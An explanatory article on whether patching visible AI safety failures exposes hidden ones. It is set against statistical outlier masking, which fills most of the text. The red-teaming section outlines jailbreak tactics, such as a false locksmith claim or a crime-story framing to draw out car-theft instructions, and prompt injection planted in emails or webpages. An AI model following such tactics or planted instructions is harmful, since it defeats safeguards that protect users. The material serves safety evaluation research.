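# Does suppressing the most visible unsafe behaviours of AI models expose others?

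## The patch-and-retest loop and four reasons a new failure can appear

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing writing. That writing includes abuse, fraud and instructions for making weapons, and the trained model can produce all of these on request. Developers therefore train it further to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. This rarely works completely at the first attempt, so they test the model, correct the failures they find and test again, often several times before release and again afterwards.

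Each new test may turn up unsafe behaviour that the previous test did not find. If the behaviour was there all along, the earlier test was incomplete and the correction helped to reveal it. If the correction caused it, further corrections may cause more, and the process may never end.

### How a round works

Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves unsafely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly to include a model's limitations and potential for misuse. Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, which tests every model with the same fixed set of questions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, points out that benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure only the kinds of harm someone has already thought of.

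A failure is a kind of unsafe behaviour that a model shows under some conditions. Each bad answer is one instance of a failure, and a failure may have thousands. A failure's salience is how easy it is to notice, and failures that are frequent, severe or easy to trigger are more salient. For a cue that a model has learned to react to, such as a particular word in a request, salience means how strongly the cue affects the output. Tests usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce unsafe behaviour.

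A patch is any change meant to remove a failure, and it is often more training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adversarial training, in which developers write attacks that draw out harmful behaviour and then train the model to refuse them. A patch can also change the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to an assistant that operates a web browser. After its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or webpage that the assistant will read, OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

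One pass of red-teaming, patching and testing again is a round, and repeated rounds make up the patch-and-retest loop. Microsoft called its version a "break-fix" cycle when it released Phi-3, a family of small language models, in 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, set out five stages:

1. The team assembled safety training data, some of it from public sources and some written to deal with specific risks that the red team had reported.
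2. They trained the model on this data, mixed with ordinary material.
3. They ran benchmarks on the resulting versions and chose candidates for release.
4. A separate red team attacked the candidates. Its members played both a user who simply asks for harmful content and a more skilled one who uses coded text and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training.
5. From the benchmarks and the red team's findings, the team listed the remaining weaknesses, and the list shaped the data for the next round.

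They repeated this several times and concluded that a single round of training would not have been enough.

Software can now do most of this work. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which programs attack the current model and an automated research process tries different ways of training on the successful attacks. The best retrained version replaces the current model only if it still follows instructions well and does not decline too many harmless requests, a side effect of training against harmful ones called over-refusal.

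### Four explanations for a late discovery

*ARES* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding and repairing failures, reports that a first search found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% and that a second search, after the repair, found them at 4.3%. The remaining vulnerabilities were of a different kind and often involved complicated reasoning or requests whose harmfulness was debatable. The two percentages don't show whether these vulnerabilities were already in the original model or whether the repair contributed to them.

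To tell the possibilities apart, suppose that a company does not want its assistant to explain how to start a car without the key. In round one, testers discover that claiming to be a locksmith can get the assistant to explain it. They make 100 attempts, almost all with this claim, and 40 succeed. The company then trains the assistant to decline. In round two, the locksmith claim no longer works, but when the testers ask for a crime story about a car thief, 12 of 100 stories contain working instructions. Nobody reported anything about stories in round one.

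The story failure may have been hidden, meaning that it was just as common before the patch but the testers hadn't found it. If so, the old assistant also put working instructions into about 12 stories in 100. The locksmith claim worked so well that the testers had no reason to try stories until it stopped working. Statisticians call a similar effect masking, in which extreme data points keep a test from detecting others.

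Or the patch may have made an existing failure more common. Suppose the old assistant gave instructions in 3 stories out of 100. Every example in the new training data included a claimed profession, such as locksmith or mechanic, and the assistant learned to treat such claims as the sign of a bad request. It now declines less often when a request contains no such claim, and it gives instructions in 12 stories out of 100.

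The patch may also have created the failure. The old assistant wrote car-theft scenes with no technical detail. The company wanted less curt refusals, so the training examples showed the assistant declining and offering a short piece of fiction instead. The assistant learned to move the answer into the fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations may accidentally introduce new risks. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) expected new failures to emerge after each update, so they retrained their attacking model every round. Both raise this as a possibility rather than an observation.

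The remaining explanation has nothing to do with the patch. The old and new assistants both give instructions in 12 stories out of 100, and the testers found this in round two because the company had given them a new instruction sheet that suggested trying fiction. Like the failure in the earlier account, this one was hidden in round one, but it was exposed by the new sheet rather than by the removal of a more salient failure.

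Changes of this sort can have large effects. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote them to name different harms with more or less precision. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, with the same method and settings, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. The wording alone changed the attack success rate. Examples of harm were associated with higher rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to higher rates than descriptions in between. Because the attacker was a language model, the size of the effect on human testers is unknown.

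Replacing the tester can matter even more. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for red-teaming. When this model and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, the model succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. A developer who switched from the human testers to the automated one between rounds would see many new failures even if the tested model had not changed.

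### The saved-model comparison

A developer can distinguish most of these explanations by saving a copy of the model before each patch and running the later round's tests on that copy too. If the saved copy fails as often as the patched model, the failure existed before the patch. If it fails less often, the patch probably made an existing failure more common, and if it never fails, the patch probably created the failure.

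This leaves one pair unseparated, because a failure that a more salient one had concealed and a failure that only new testing methods exposed both look the same on the saved model. To tell them apart, the developer has to repeat round one's procedure on the patched model, with the old instructions, the old budget and similar testers. Replaying the old list of prompts will not do, since it contains hardly any stories. If testers with the old instructions now get to the stories by themselves, removing the locksmith failure was enough to expose them. For the invented case the results would look like this:

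| Explanation | Saved model: stories with instructions | Patched model: stories with instructions | Round one's procedure repeated on the patched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the locksmith failure | 12 in 100 | 12 in 100 | finds the story failure |
| Strengthened by the patch | 3 in 100 | 12 in 100 | finds the story failure |
| Created by the patch | 0 in 100 | 12 in 100 | finds the story failure |
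| Testers changed what they tried | 12 in 100 | 12 in 100 | does not find it |

Real results will be messier, partly because more than one explanation can hold at once and partly because of chance. A model that gives instructions in 3 stories out of 100 on average will still give none in a run of 100 about one time in twenty. If the average is 1 in 100, this happens more than a third of the time. Finding no failures in the saved model is therefore weak evidence that the patch created the failure, unless the developer has run many hundreds of attempts.

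The choice of tests can mislead too. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that language-comprehension tests built from questions one model had answered wrongly lower that model's score more than other models' scores. Choosing requests by their results on one version of the assistant can create the same bias. Suppose that any story request has a 12% chance of success on either version, purely at random. If the developer keeps only the 12 requests that worked on the patched version and replays them on the saved one, one or two will work. The patch then appears to have made things far worse, although it changed nothing. Replaying all 100 requests is safer, and writing new ones without first trying them on either version is safer still.

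*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to this comparison for a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. From round two on, every message went to both the original classifier and the latest patched one. In round two, 31.1% of messages got past both and only 0.6% got past the patched classifier alone. In round three, the figures were 18.3% and 0.8%. In both rounds, more than 95% of the messages that got past the patched classifier also got past the original, which suggests that most exploited old weaknesses and that the patches had created very few new ones. However, the workers scored a point only when a message got past both classifiers, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that a patch had created.

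### What a falling attack success rate leaves open

In the invented case, the attack success rate drops from 40% to 12% under all four explanations. The number reflects both the patch's effect on the locksmith claim and whatever the testers happened to try next.

The attack success rate can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, with the same goals, criteria for success and way of counting attempts. Many studies count a goal as reached if any one of several tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If a developer allows more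 tries in round two, the rate can rise even though the model hasn't changed.

Mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was unsafe, can also distort the results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A patch that changes the style of a model's answers could likewise change the measured rate between rounds even if the true rate stayed the same.

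Even when the measurement stays the same, the trend depends on which prompts are tested. Between the first and second rounds of Ge and colleagues' loop, unsafe answers fell from 15.4% to 10.1% on a fixed set of prompts but rose from 29.7% to 31.9% on freshly generated attacks. OpenAI says a model can also look safer because it refuses more requests or has become less capable.

### What "converge" could mean

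Whether the patch-and-retest loop converges depends on what counts as finished. The strictest standard is that no failures remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is out of reach, and cite a theoretical result that some long enough prompt will elicit any output that has a probability above zero under a language model. Safety training can make an output less likely without making it impossible. *ARES* also reports that trying to remove the last few failures typically makes a model refuse too much.

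Convergence can also mean, more modestly, that failures become rarer in ordinary use. This definition focuses on people who mean no harm and run into unsafe behaviour by accident, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probably worse than the same output reaching someone who worked to get it. Convergence in this sense is possible even if known failures are never fixed. If hardly anyone asks the assistant for stories about car thieves, the story failure adds almost nothing to the rate.

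The third reading is that even a determined attacker cannot find a failure. A rare failure still counts, because the attacker searches for the prompt that triggers it. Security engineers usually settle for the weaker goal of making attacks unprofitable. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and in the same passage expects the real-world risk to keep falling. Both can be true, because harm can become less frequent even if attackers can still find failures.

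The loop that Zheng and colleagues built can also stop while the attack programs are still succeeding. It ends when no retrained version passes its checks or when it reaches a preset number of rounds.

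## How outliers hide one another

Masking is a problem in detecting outliers, which are observations that don't seem to belong with the rest of a data set. An outlier may be a typing error, a faulty instrument reading or a real exception that deserves study, so analysts want to find outliers before deciding what to do about them. Some standard tests that work well on a single outlier fail completely when there are two.

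### Testing one suspicious reading

Grubbs's test is among the best known. It goes back to Grubbs (1950), in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*, and measures how far the most extreme observation lies from the mean, in units of the standard deviation *s*:

G = max|x − mean| / s

To get *s*, square each observation's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of observations and take the square root. The result is roughly how far a typical observation is from the mean.

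Every sample has a most extreme observation, so a large G is evidence of an outlier only if ordinary data would rarely produce a G that large. Larger samples produce large values of G more often. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) give figures for a normal distribution (a bell curve) in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*. A single value lies more than three standard deviations above the true mean about once in 740 draws. The largest of 40 values does so in 5.3% of samples, and the largest of 100 in 12.6%.

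The test therefore compares G with a critical value that rises with the sample size *n*. At the 5% level, the critical value is the one that G would exceed in only 5% of samples if all the data came from one normal distribution. For a suspiciously high reading it is

(n − 1)/√n × √(t² / (n − 2 + t²))

where *t* is the value that Student's t distribution, with n − 2 degrees of freedom, exceeds with probability 0.05/n. Dividing by *n* allows for the fact that any of the *n* readings could have turned out to be the largest.

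*Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses eight mass spectrometer measurements of a uranium isotope as an example. The measurements are 199.31, 199.53, 200.19, 200.82, 201.92, 201.95, 202.18 and 245.57.

The mean is 206.43 and the standard deviation is 15.85. The last reading is 39.14 above the mean, so G is 39.14/15.85, or about 2.47. The critical value for eight readings is 2.03, so the test flags 245.57 as an outlier.

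The other seven readings are very close together, with a mean of 200.84 and a standard deviation of only 1.20, so 245.57 is about 37 standard deviations from their mean. G is much smaller because its calculation includes the suspicious reading, which raises the mean by more than 5 and makes the standard deviation thirteen times larger.

### Adding a second outlier

Suppose the spectrometer gives 245.57 a second time. There are now nine readings, with a mean of 210.78 and a standard deviation of 19.75. The two high readings are each 34.79 above the mean, so G is 1.76. The critical value for nine readings is 2.11, so the test finds no outliers.

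Larger errors would not have helped. If both high readings had been 1,000, G would still have been 1.76.

To see why, suppose that *k* of the *n* readings, a minority, are outliers. The other readings are all equal, and each outlier lies a distance *D* above them.

1. The outliers pull the mean up by kD/n, so each outlier is D(n − k)/n above the mean.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to D²k(n − k)/n. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives s = D√(k(n − k)/(n(n − 1))).
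3. G is the distance in step 1 divided by *s*. *D* appears in both and cancels, which leaves

G = √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk))

Real readings also vary a little, which increases *s* and makes G slightly smaller. The formula therefore gives the maximum G for *k* equal outliers, however distant they are.

A single outlier can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, where n is the number of readings. For eight readings the limit is 2.475, so the value of 2.47 in NIST's example was already close to the maximum. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use this limit to criticise a popular rule of thumb that labels any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. In a sample of ten the limit is 2.85, so the rule can never label anything as an outlier.

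The limit falls quickly as *k* increases:

| Readings | Critical value (5%) | Highest possible G, one outlier | Two equal outliers | Three equal outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.11 | 2.67 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 2.41 | 3.61 | 2.46 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 2.56 | 4.25 | 2.92 | 2.32 |

With fewer than 15 readings, Grubbs's test cannot flag two equal high outliers at this significance level. With 20 readings, it can flag two but not three.

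Statisticians knew about this before Grubbs's paper. In *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and a Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936) studied a criterion that differs from G only in dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when computing *s*. They drew five small samples with obvious outliers, and the criterion detected an outlier only in the sample that had just one. They showed that in small samples it can reject at most one observation, however mixed the data, and that it can reject neither of the two most extreme observations if they are close together.

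Outliers on opposite sides of the mean can also hide each other. If one of nine readings is far too high and another is equally far too low, their effects on the mean cancel, but both still increase the standard deviation. Pearson and Chandra Sekar's result for this case, converted to Grubbs's version of *s*, limits G to √((n − 1)/2), which is 2.0 for nine readings. The critical value for a two-sided test is 2.215, so the test misses both outliers.

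A test designed for pairs would have detected the two readings of 245.57. Grubbs proposed one that removes the two largest observations, then divides the sum of squared distances for the remaining data by the sum for all the data. Here the ratio is 0.003, so the two high readings account for 99.7% of the variation. But the analyst must decide beforehand to look for two high outliers. Pearson and Chandra Sekar compared this to the position of a carpenter called to an unknown job with only one tool. They also warned against choosing the test after looking at the data, because almost any sample has some feature that would look exceptional if tested alone.

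### Masking and swamping

A test for outliers can miss a real outlier or flag an ordinary observation. When the outliers themselves cause these mistakes, *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures* (Schultze and Pawlitschko, 2000) calls the first masking and the second swamping, following *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993).

A test may miss an outlier because it isn't very far out, and a test at the 5% level will flag something in 5% of samples that contain no outliers. Neither error is masking or swamping in this sense, because other outliers didn't cause it. Usage varies, though, and *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) uses "swamping" for any tendency to label good observations as outliers.

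Judging whether a test has missed a real outlier also requires a definition of outliers that doesn't depend on the test. Davies and Gather define an outlier as any observation, wherever it came from, that lies in a region where the model for the good observations would hardly ever produce one.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of swamping with eleven measurements of the strength of gear teeth:

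1958, 2185, 2210, 2250, 2251, 2263, 2275, 2311, 2329, 2353, 2431

Only 1958 stands out. Suppose that an analyst wrongly suspects the two lowest values, 1958 and 2185, and applies the test for pairs. Removing them leaves about 25% of the variation. Ordinary data would usually leave more than the critical value of 27%, so both values are classed as outliers. Yet if the analyst removes only 1958 and runs Grubbs's test on the other ten values, G for 2185 is 1.39, well below the critical value of 2.18. The pair failed the test because of 1958 alone. If 1958 had been lower still, even less variation would have remained, and almost any value paired with it would have been classed as an outlier.

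According to *GRUBBS TEST*, part of the documentation for NIST's Dataplot software, testing for too few outliers can cause masking, and testing for too many can cause swamping.

### How many outliers a test can withstand

The masking breakdown point of an outlier test is the smallest share of outliers in a sample that can make the test miss an outlier, however large. For Grubbs's test with nine readings, it is two in nine, or 22%, because the test always catches a single outlier that is distant enough but can miss two.

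Schultze and Pawlitschko calculated breakdown points for data that follow an exponential distribution, a common model for lifetimes, such as how long a component works before it fails. Only unusually long lifetimes count as outliers here, so a test can divide the longest lifetime by a measure of the typical lifetime and flag that longest lifetime if the ratio is too high. The classical measure is the mean.

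Suppose that *k* of *n* lifetimes are outliers with the same length *x*, and that the ordinary ones add up to *S*. The mean is (S + kx)/n, and the ratio is

x / mean = nx/(S + kx)

As *x* grows, *S* matters less, and the ratio approaches n/k without reaching it. With 20 lifetimes, the critical value at the 5% level is 20 × (1 − (0.05/20)^(1/19)), or about 5.4. With three equal outliers, the ratio can get close to 20/3, or about 6.7, so the test flags them if they are long enough. With four, the ratio always stays below 5, so the test misses them even if they are a million times longer than the other lifetimes. Its masking breakdown point is therefore four in twenty, or 20%.

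Below the breakdown point the outliers still make one another harder to detect. Schultze and Pawlitschko derive a formula for the longest outlier that the test can be expected to miss. For 20 lifetimes it gives:

| Equal outliers among 20 lifetimes | Length needed for detection, as a multiple of the average ordinary lifetime |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 24.4 |
| 4 | no length is enough |

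If all 20 lifetimes were ordinary, there would be only a 5% chance that any exceeded 5.97 times the average. Three lifetimes of 20 times the average are therefore far outside the normal range, but the test does not flag them. A high breakdown point guarantees only that a test will catch sufficiently extreme outliers, so the test can still miss moderate ones.

More data doesn't solve the problem. The longest of many ordinary lifetimes tends to be longer than the longest of a few, so the critical value rises with the sample size. A smaller share of outliers is then enough to keep the ratio below the critical value. The breakdown point falls to 14% for 100 lifetimes and about 10% for 1,000, and it approaches zero as the sample grows.

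The result changes if the yardstick is based on the median, the middle value when the data are in order. In an exponential distribution the median is the mean times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, so dividing the sample median by 0.69 gives another estimate of the average lifetime. The median of 20 lifetimes is halfway between the tenth and eleventh shortest. Even if the nine longest lifetimes are outliers, those two are ordinary, so the yardstick stays within the ordinary range however long the outliers are. The ratio can then grow without limit, and the test will detect any outlier that is long enough.

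With ten outliers, the eleventh lifetime is an outlier, and the yardstick grows with the outliers. If the outliers are all equal, the ratio approaches 1.39, which is below any reasonable critical value. The masking breakdown point is therefore 1/2. Schultze and Pawlitschko regard this as the best useful value, since it makes no sense to call more than half of a sample outliers.

A test also has a swamping breakdown point, the smallest share of outliers that can make it mistake an ordinary observation for an arbitrarily extreme outlier. This is at least 1/2 whether the test uses the mean or the median. Very long outliers raise the mean, which makes an ordinary lifetime smaller in comparison, so a test that is easy to mask can still be hard to swamp.

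### The yardstick causes the masking

The two readings of 245.57 are just as extreme as the single one was. Grubbs's test misses them because they change the mean and standard deviation that it uses to detect outliers. The masking disappears if we replace these with measures that the two readings affect less.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find the MAD, take each observation's distance from the median, ignore the sign, and find the median of those distances. The score for an observation *x* is then

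0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

If the data are normal, the factor 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as a number of standard deviations. They suggest labelling an observation a possible outlier if its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

The nine spectrometer readings have a median of 201.92 and a MAD of 1.73. The other seven readings score between about −1 and 1, while the two readings of 245.57, which Grubbs's test missed, each score about 17.

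Analysts can also detect hidden outliers by using a standard deviation from another source, such as a long record of earlier measurements, which Dataplot allows. If the laboratory knew that its spectrometer had a standard deviation of 1.20, the two high readings would be 29 standard deviations above the mean, even though they still pull the mean upwards. The critical value in that case is about 2.4.

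With several variables, the mean and standard deviation can mislead even more. Cerioli and colleagues describe a standard test that measures each observation's distance from the centre of the data, accounting for how the variables vary together. A few outliers can distort both the centre and the pattern of variation so badly that the outliers probably won't have the largest distances. They report that estimates with a high breakdown point have proved a practical solution.

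These estimates have a drawback when the data contain no outliers. Because the MAD depends so little on extreme values, it uses less of the information in the sample. In simulations that Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite, the MAD was only 35% as efficient as the standard deviation for samples of 20 normal observations, meaning that it varied much more from one sample to the next. When one of the 20 observations came from a distribution ten times as wide, the MAD was the more efficient of the two. It was 41% as efficient as the best estimator for that situation, compared with 11% for the standard deviation.

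The MAD is a less stable measure of spread, so it can also produce more false alarms. About one in ten clean samples of ten observations contains a MAD-based score beyond 3.41, so the suggested cutoff of 3.5 gives a false alarm in nearly 10% of such samples. A cutoff of 4.19 would reduce that rate to 5%, and the two spectrometer readings would still easily exceed it.

Cerioli and colleagues think false alarms are a serious drawback in some applications. Analysts who use robust distances commonly test each observation separately at a level of about 2.5%, so they should expect at least one false alarm in most data sets of realistic size. An anti-fraud office that screens hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets would get too many false leads to investigate. Stricter cutoffs reduce the number of false alarms but can also make real outliers harder to detect.

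An analyst who prefers to keep the mean and standard deviation could try removing outliers one at a time, but Grubbs's test flags none of the nine spectrometer readings, so nothing would be removed.

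## Removing outliers step by step

Deleting one outlier can expose another. Suppose the two faulty spectrometer readings had been 245.57 and 1,000 instead of 245.57 twice. The nine readings then have a mean of 294.61 and a standard deviation of 264.94. Grubbs's test flags 1,000, because its G of 2.66 is above the critical value of 2.11. At this point 245.57 looks ordinary, because it is 49 below the mean, while the seven good readings are all more than 90 below it.

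If the analyst deletes 1,000, the original eight readings remain, and the test flags 245.57 as before. A third test, on the seven good readings, flags nothing.

### Inward testing

Taking out the most extreme item, recomputing and looking at the next is called stepwise removal, or peeling. Inward testing is peeling with a simple stopping rule:

1. Test the most extreme observation.
2. If the test flags it, delete it and recalculate the mean and standard deviation.
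3. Repeat until the test flags nothing.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar described this procedure in 1936, adapting a suggestion by Student, after whom the t distribution is named. They mentioned it mainly to point out two problems. The procedure "may never get started" even when the outliers are obvious, as with the two equal readings of 245.57, and nobody had worked out how often a series of tests would delete good data.

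They also calculated how large a sample must be for one application of their criterion to reject several observations. At a level that wrongly rejects one observation in every ten clean samples, the sample must have at least 11 observations to reject more than one, 22 to reject more than two and 32 to reject more than three. These minimums apply in the best case, when all the other observations are identical.

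### Outward testing

Outward testing, which the statistician Bernard Rosner introduced in 1975, reverses the order. The analyst first sets aside the most extreme observations, as many as could plausibly be outliers, and presumes that the remaining core is clean. The analyst then tests the observations set aside, starting with the least extreme. If an observation passes, it joins the core and the analyst moves to the next most extreme one. If it fails, the analyst labels it and everything beyond it as outliers.

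Outward testing prevents the kind of masking that stops inward testing. If the analyst has set aside enough observations, the first real outlier is tested when no other outlier is in the data to inflate the scale estimate. For exponential lifetimes, Schultze and Pawlitschko proved that outward testing has a masking breakdown point of at least 1/2, even when it uses the ordinary mean to estimate scale.

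Outward testing can still miss outliers. The worst arrangement Schultze and Pawlitschko identified is a string of outliers, each just close enough to the core to pass. Each outlier that joins the core slightly raises the cutoff, so the next one can be further out and still pass.

Inward testing is also more likely to flag good data as outliers. In simulations with many outliers, the inward tests sometimes classified fewer than 85% of the ordinary lifetimes correctly, while the outward tests nearly always got at least 90% right. Schultze and Pawlitschko attribute this to the critical values that inward tests use after the first step, which are calculated as if the sample had never contained any outliers.

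The choice of procedure can greatly change which measurements are flagged as outliers. Schultze and Pawlitschko tried eight procedures on 15 measurements of how long an insulating fluid withstood a high voltage. When they compared each time with the mean, inward testing flagged nothing and outward testing flagged the five longest times. When they used the median instead, inward testing flagged seven, the maximum allowed, and outward testing flagged six. Schultze and Pawlitschko suspected that the times didn't follow an exponential distribution. A test that assumes the wrong model of ordinary data may report outliers where there are none.

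### Rosner's generalised ESD test

In 1983 Rosner published a test that separates deleting observations from deciding how many are outliers. It is called the generalised extreme Studentized deviate test, or generalised ESD test. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* gives the procedure:

1. Choose an upper limit *r* on the number of outliers.
2. Calculate R₁, which is Grubbs's G for the whole sample.
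3. Delete that observation whether or not R₁ is large, and recalculate the mean and standard deviation to get R₂. Continue until there are *r* statistics.
4. Compare each Rᵢ with its own critical value λᵢ. The number of outliers is the largest *i* for which Rᵢ is greater than λᵢ.

Each critical value comes from the formula for Grubbs's test, applied to the n − i + 1 observations that remain at step *i*. The test covers outliers on both sides of the mean, so the probability that defines *t* is halved to 0.05/(2(n − i + 1)).

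NIST works through Rosner's own example, which has 54 observations and an upper limit of ten outliers. Most of the observations are between 0.5 and 4, and the five largest are 4.30, 4.64, 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. The first six steps are:

| Step | Observation deleted | Distance from mean | Standard deviation | Rᵢ | λᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.01 | 3.69 | 1.18 | 3.118 | 3.158 |
| 2 | 5.42 | 3.17 | 1.08 | 2.942 | 3.151 |
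| 3 | 5.34 | 3.15 | 0.99 | 3.179 | 3.143 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 2.51 | 0.89 | 2.810 | 3.136 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 2.815 | 3.128 |
| 6 | 4.30 | 2.17 | 0.76 | 2.848 | 3.120 |

The last four statistics are also below their critical values. Only R₃ exceeds its critical value, so the test reports three outliers. Inward testing would have stopped at step 1 and reported none.

The third and fourth columns show the masking. When each is tested, 5.42 and 5.34 are almost equally far from the mean, but deleting 5.42 reduces the standard deviation from 1.08 to 0.99, which puts 5.34 over the limit. Since 5.42 and 6.01 are even more extreme, the test counts them as outliers too.

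The upper limit has to be high enough. If Rosner had allowed for only two outliers, the test would have ended after step 2 with no outliers found. The result is also close, and the test requires normally distributed data, which NIST notes these data may not be.

For the nine spectrometer readings, R₁ is 1.76, below its critical value of 2.215. After one reading of 245.57 is removed, R₂ is 2.47, well above its critical value of 2.13. The test therefore finds both outliers that Grubbs's test missed. NIST considers the critical values reasonably accurate only for samples of about 15 or more, so the 5% level is approximate here.

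### The forward search

For observations that consist of several measurements, Cerioli and colleagues point out that a procedure that deletes from the outside in will miss every outlier if the largest distance is masked. The forward search, which Anthony Atkinson, Marco Riani and others developed, starts from a small core and grows it. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, turned it into a formal test. It works as follows:

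1. Choose a small starting subset that doesn't look outlying in any two-dimensional view of the data.
2. Calculate the centre and the pattern of variation from this subset alone, and use them to measure the distance of every observation.
3. Record the distance of the nearest observation outside the subset.
4. If the subset has *m* members, form a new one from the *m* + 1 observations with the smallest distances. Usually one observation joins, but sometimes several join while others leave.
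5. Repeat until the subset contains all the data.

As long as the subset contains no outliers, they can't affect the distances. Once only outliers remain outside the subset, even the nearest is far away, so the recorded distance jumps. At each step, the analyst compares this distance with a limit that data without outliers would exceed only 1% of the time.

Riani and colleagues illustrate this with six measurements on each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The recorded distance has a large peak when the subset contains about 85 notes. It then falls, because the remaining notes form a loose cluster. When one of them joins the subset, it shifts the centre and makes the next one look less remote. To count the outliers, Riani and colleagues compared the first 84 notes with the limits for a clean sample of 84, then did the same for 85 and 86. The first two samples looked clean, but the 86th note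 was a clear outlier. They concluded that there were 15 outliers, which might be the work of a second forger.

In more extreme cases, masking can bring the recorded distance back within the limits by the end of the search. Someone who looked only at the final step would then miss the cluster, even though the peak earlier in the search had revealed it.

Checking at every step makes false alarms more likely. With 1,000 observations and a 1% limit, about ten distances would exceed the limit by chance. Riani and colleagues therefore set stricter rules for what counts as a signal, so that the whole search gives a false alarm in about 1% of clean data sets. In their comparison, some established robust tests did much worse, and one meant to have a 1% false-alarm rate had a rate of 88.6%.

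### Filtering data with many measurements

When each observation has thousands of measurements, outliers can badly distort estimates without being individually extreme. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains this using normally distributed data in which *d* independent measurements each have a variance of 1. A typical good point is about √d from the true mean, or 100 when *d* is 10,000. Suppose an adversary, someone who corrupts the data on purpose, replaces 1% of the points with points that are all 100 from the true mean in the same direction. These are no further out than a typical good point, but together they move the mean by 1.

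The bad points do stand out as a group, because they raise the variance in their own direction to about 100. The good points have a variance of about 1 in any direction.

More generally, if a share ε of the points moves the mean by a distance *b*, those points must on average be b/ε away in that direction. They therefore add at least ε(b/ε)² = b²/ε to the variance. So if the variance isn't unusually large in any direction, the bad points can't have moved the mean very far. This gives the algorithm a certificate, a condition it can check on the data that guarantees an accurate answer.

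Filtering algorithms delete points until the certificate holds. One version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe repeats these steps:

1. Find the direction in which the remaining points vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what good data would produce, stop and report the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Keep the scores of the most extreme share ε of the points and set the others to zero.
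4. Delete each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

Although the bad points aren't labelled, the algorithm deletes at least as many bad points as good ones on average. Good points contribute only the normal amount of variance, so most of the excess comes from bad points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when the variance is high enough for the algorithm to continue, the bad points account for at least half of the total score. For example, if the bad points' scores add up to 120, the good points' scores add up to 20, and the highest single score is 20, the pass deletes an average of six bad points and one good one.

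The process must end because every pass deletes at least the highest-scoring point. To show that it ends with a good answer, Diakonikolas and Kane add the number of good points that are missing to the number of bad points still present. If the adversary replaced a share ε of *n* points, this count starts at 2εn. It doesn't rise on average and can't become negative, so the chance that it ever exceeds three times its starting value is at most one in three. With 1,000 points and 1% corruption, the count starts at 20 and has at least a two-thirds chance of never exceeding 60. In that case, enough good points survive for the certificate to be valid when the algorithm stops.

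The remaining chance of failure comes from unlucky deletions. Diakonikolas and Kane say that deleting points independently makes failure much less likely, and that gradually reducing the weight of suspicious points, instead of deleting them at random, removes this risk entirely.

Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, prove a similar result for estimating how measurements vary together. Unless too many good points have already been deleted, each pass of their algorithm either ends with an accurate estimate or deletes more bad points than good ones on average. The expected number of passes is at most twice the number of corrupted points, or 20 for 1,000 points with 1% corruption.

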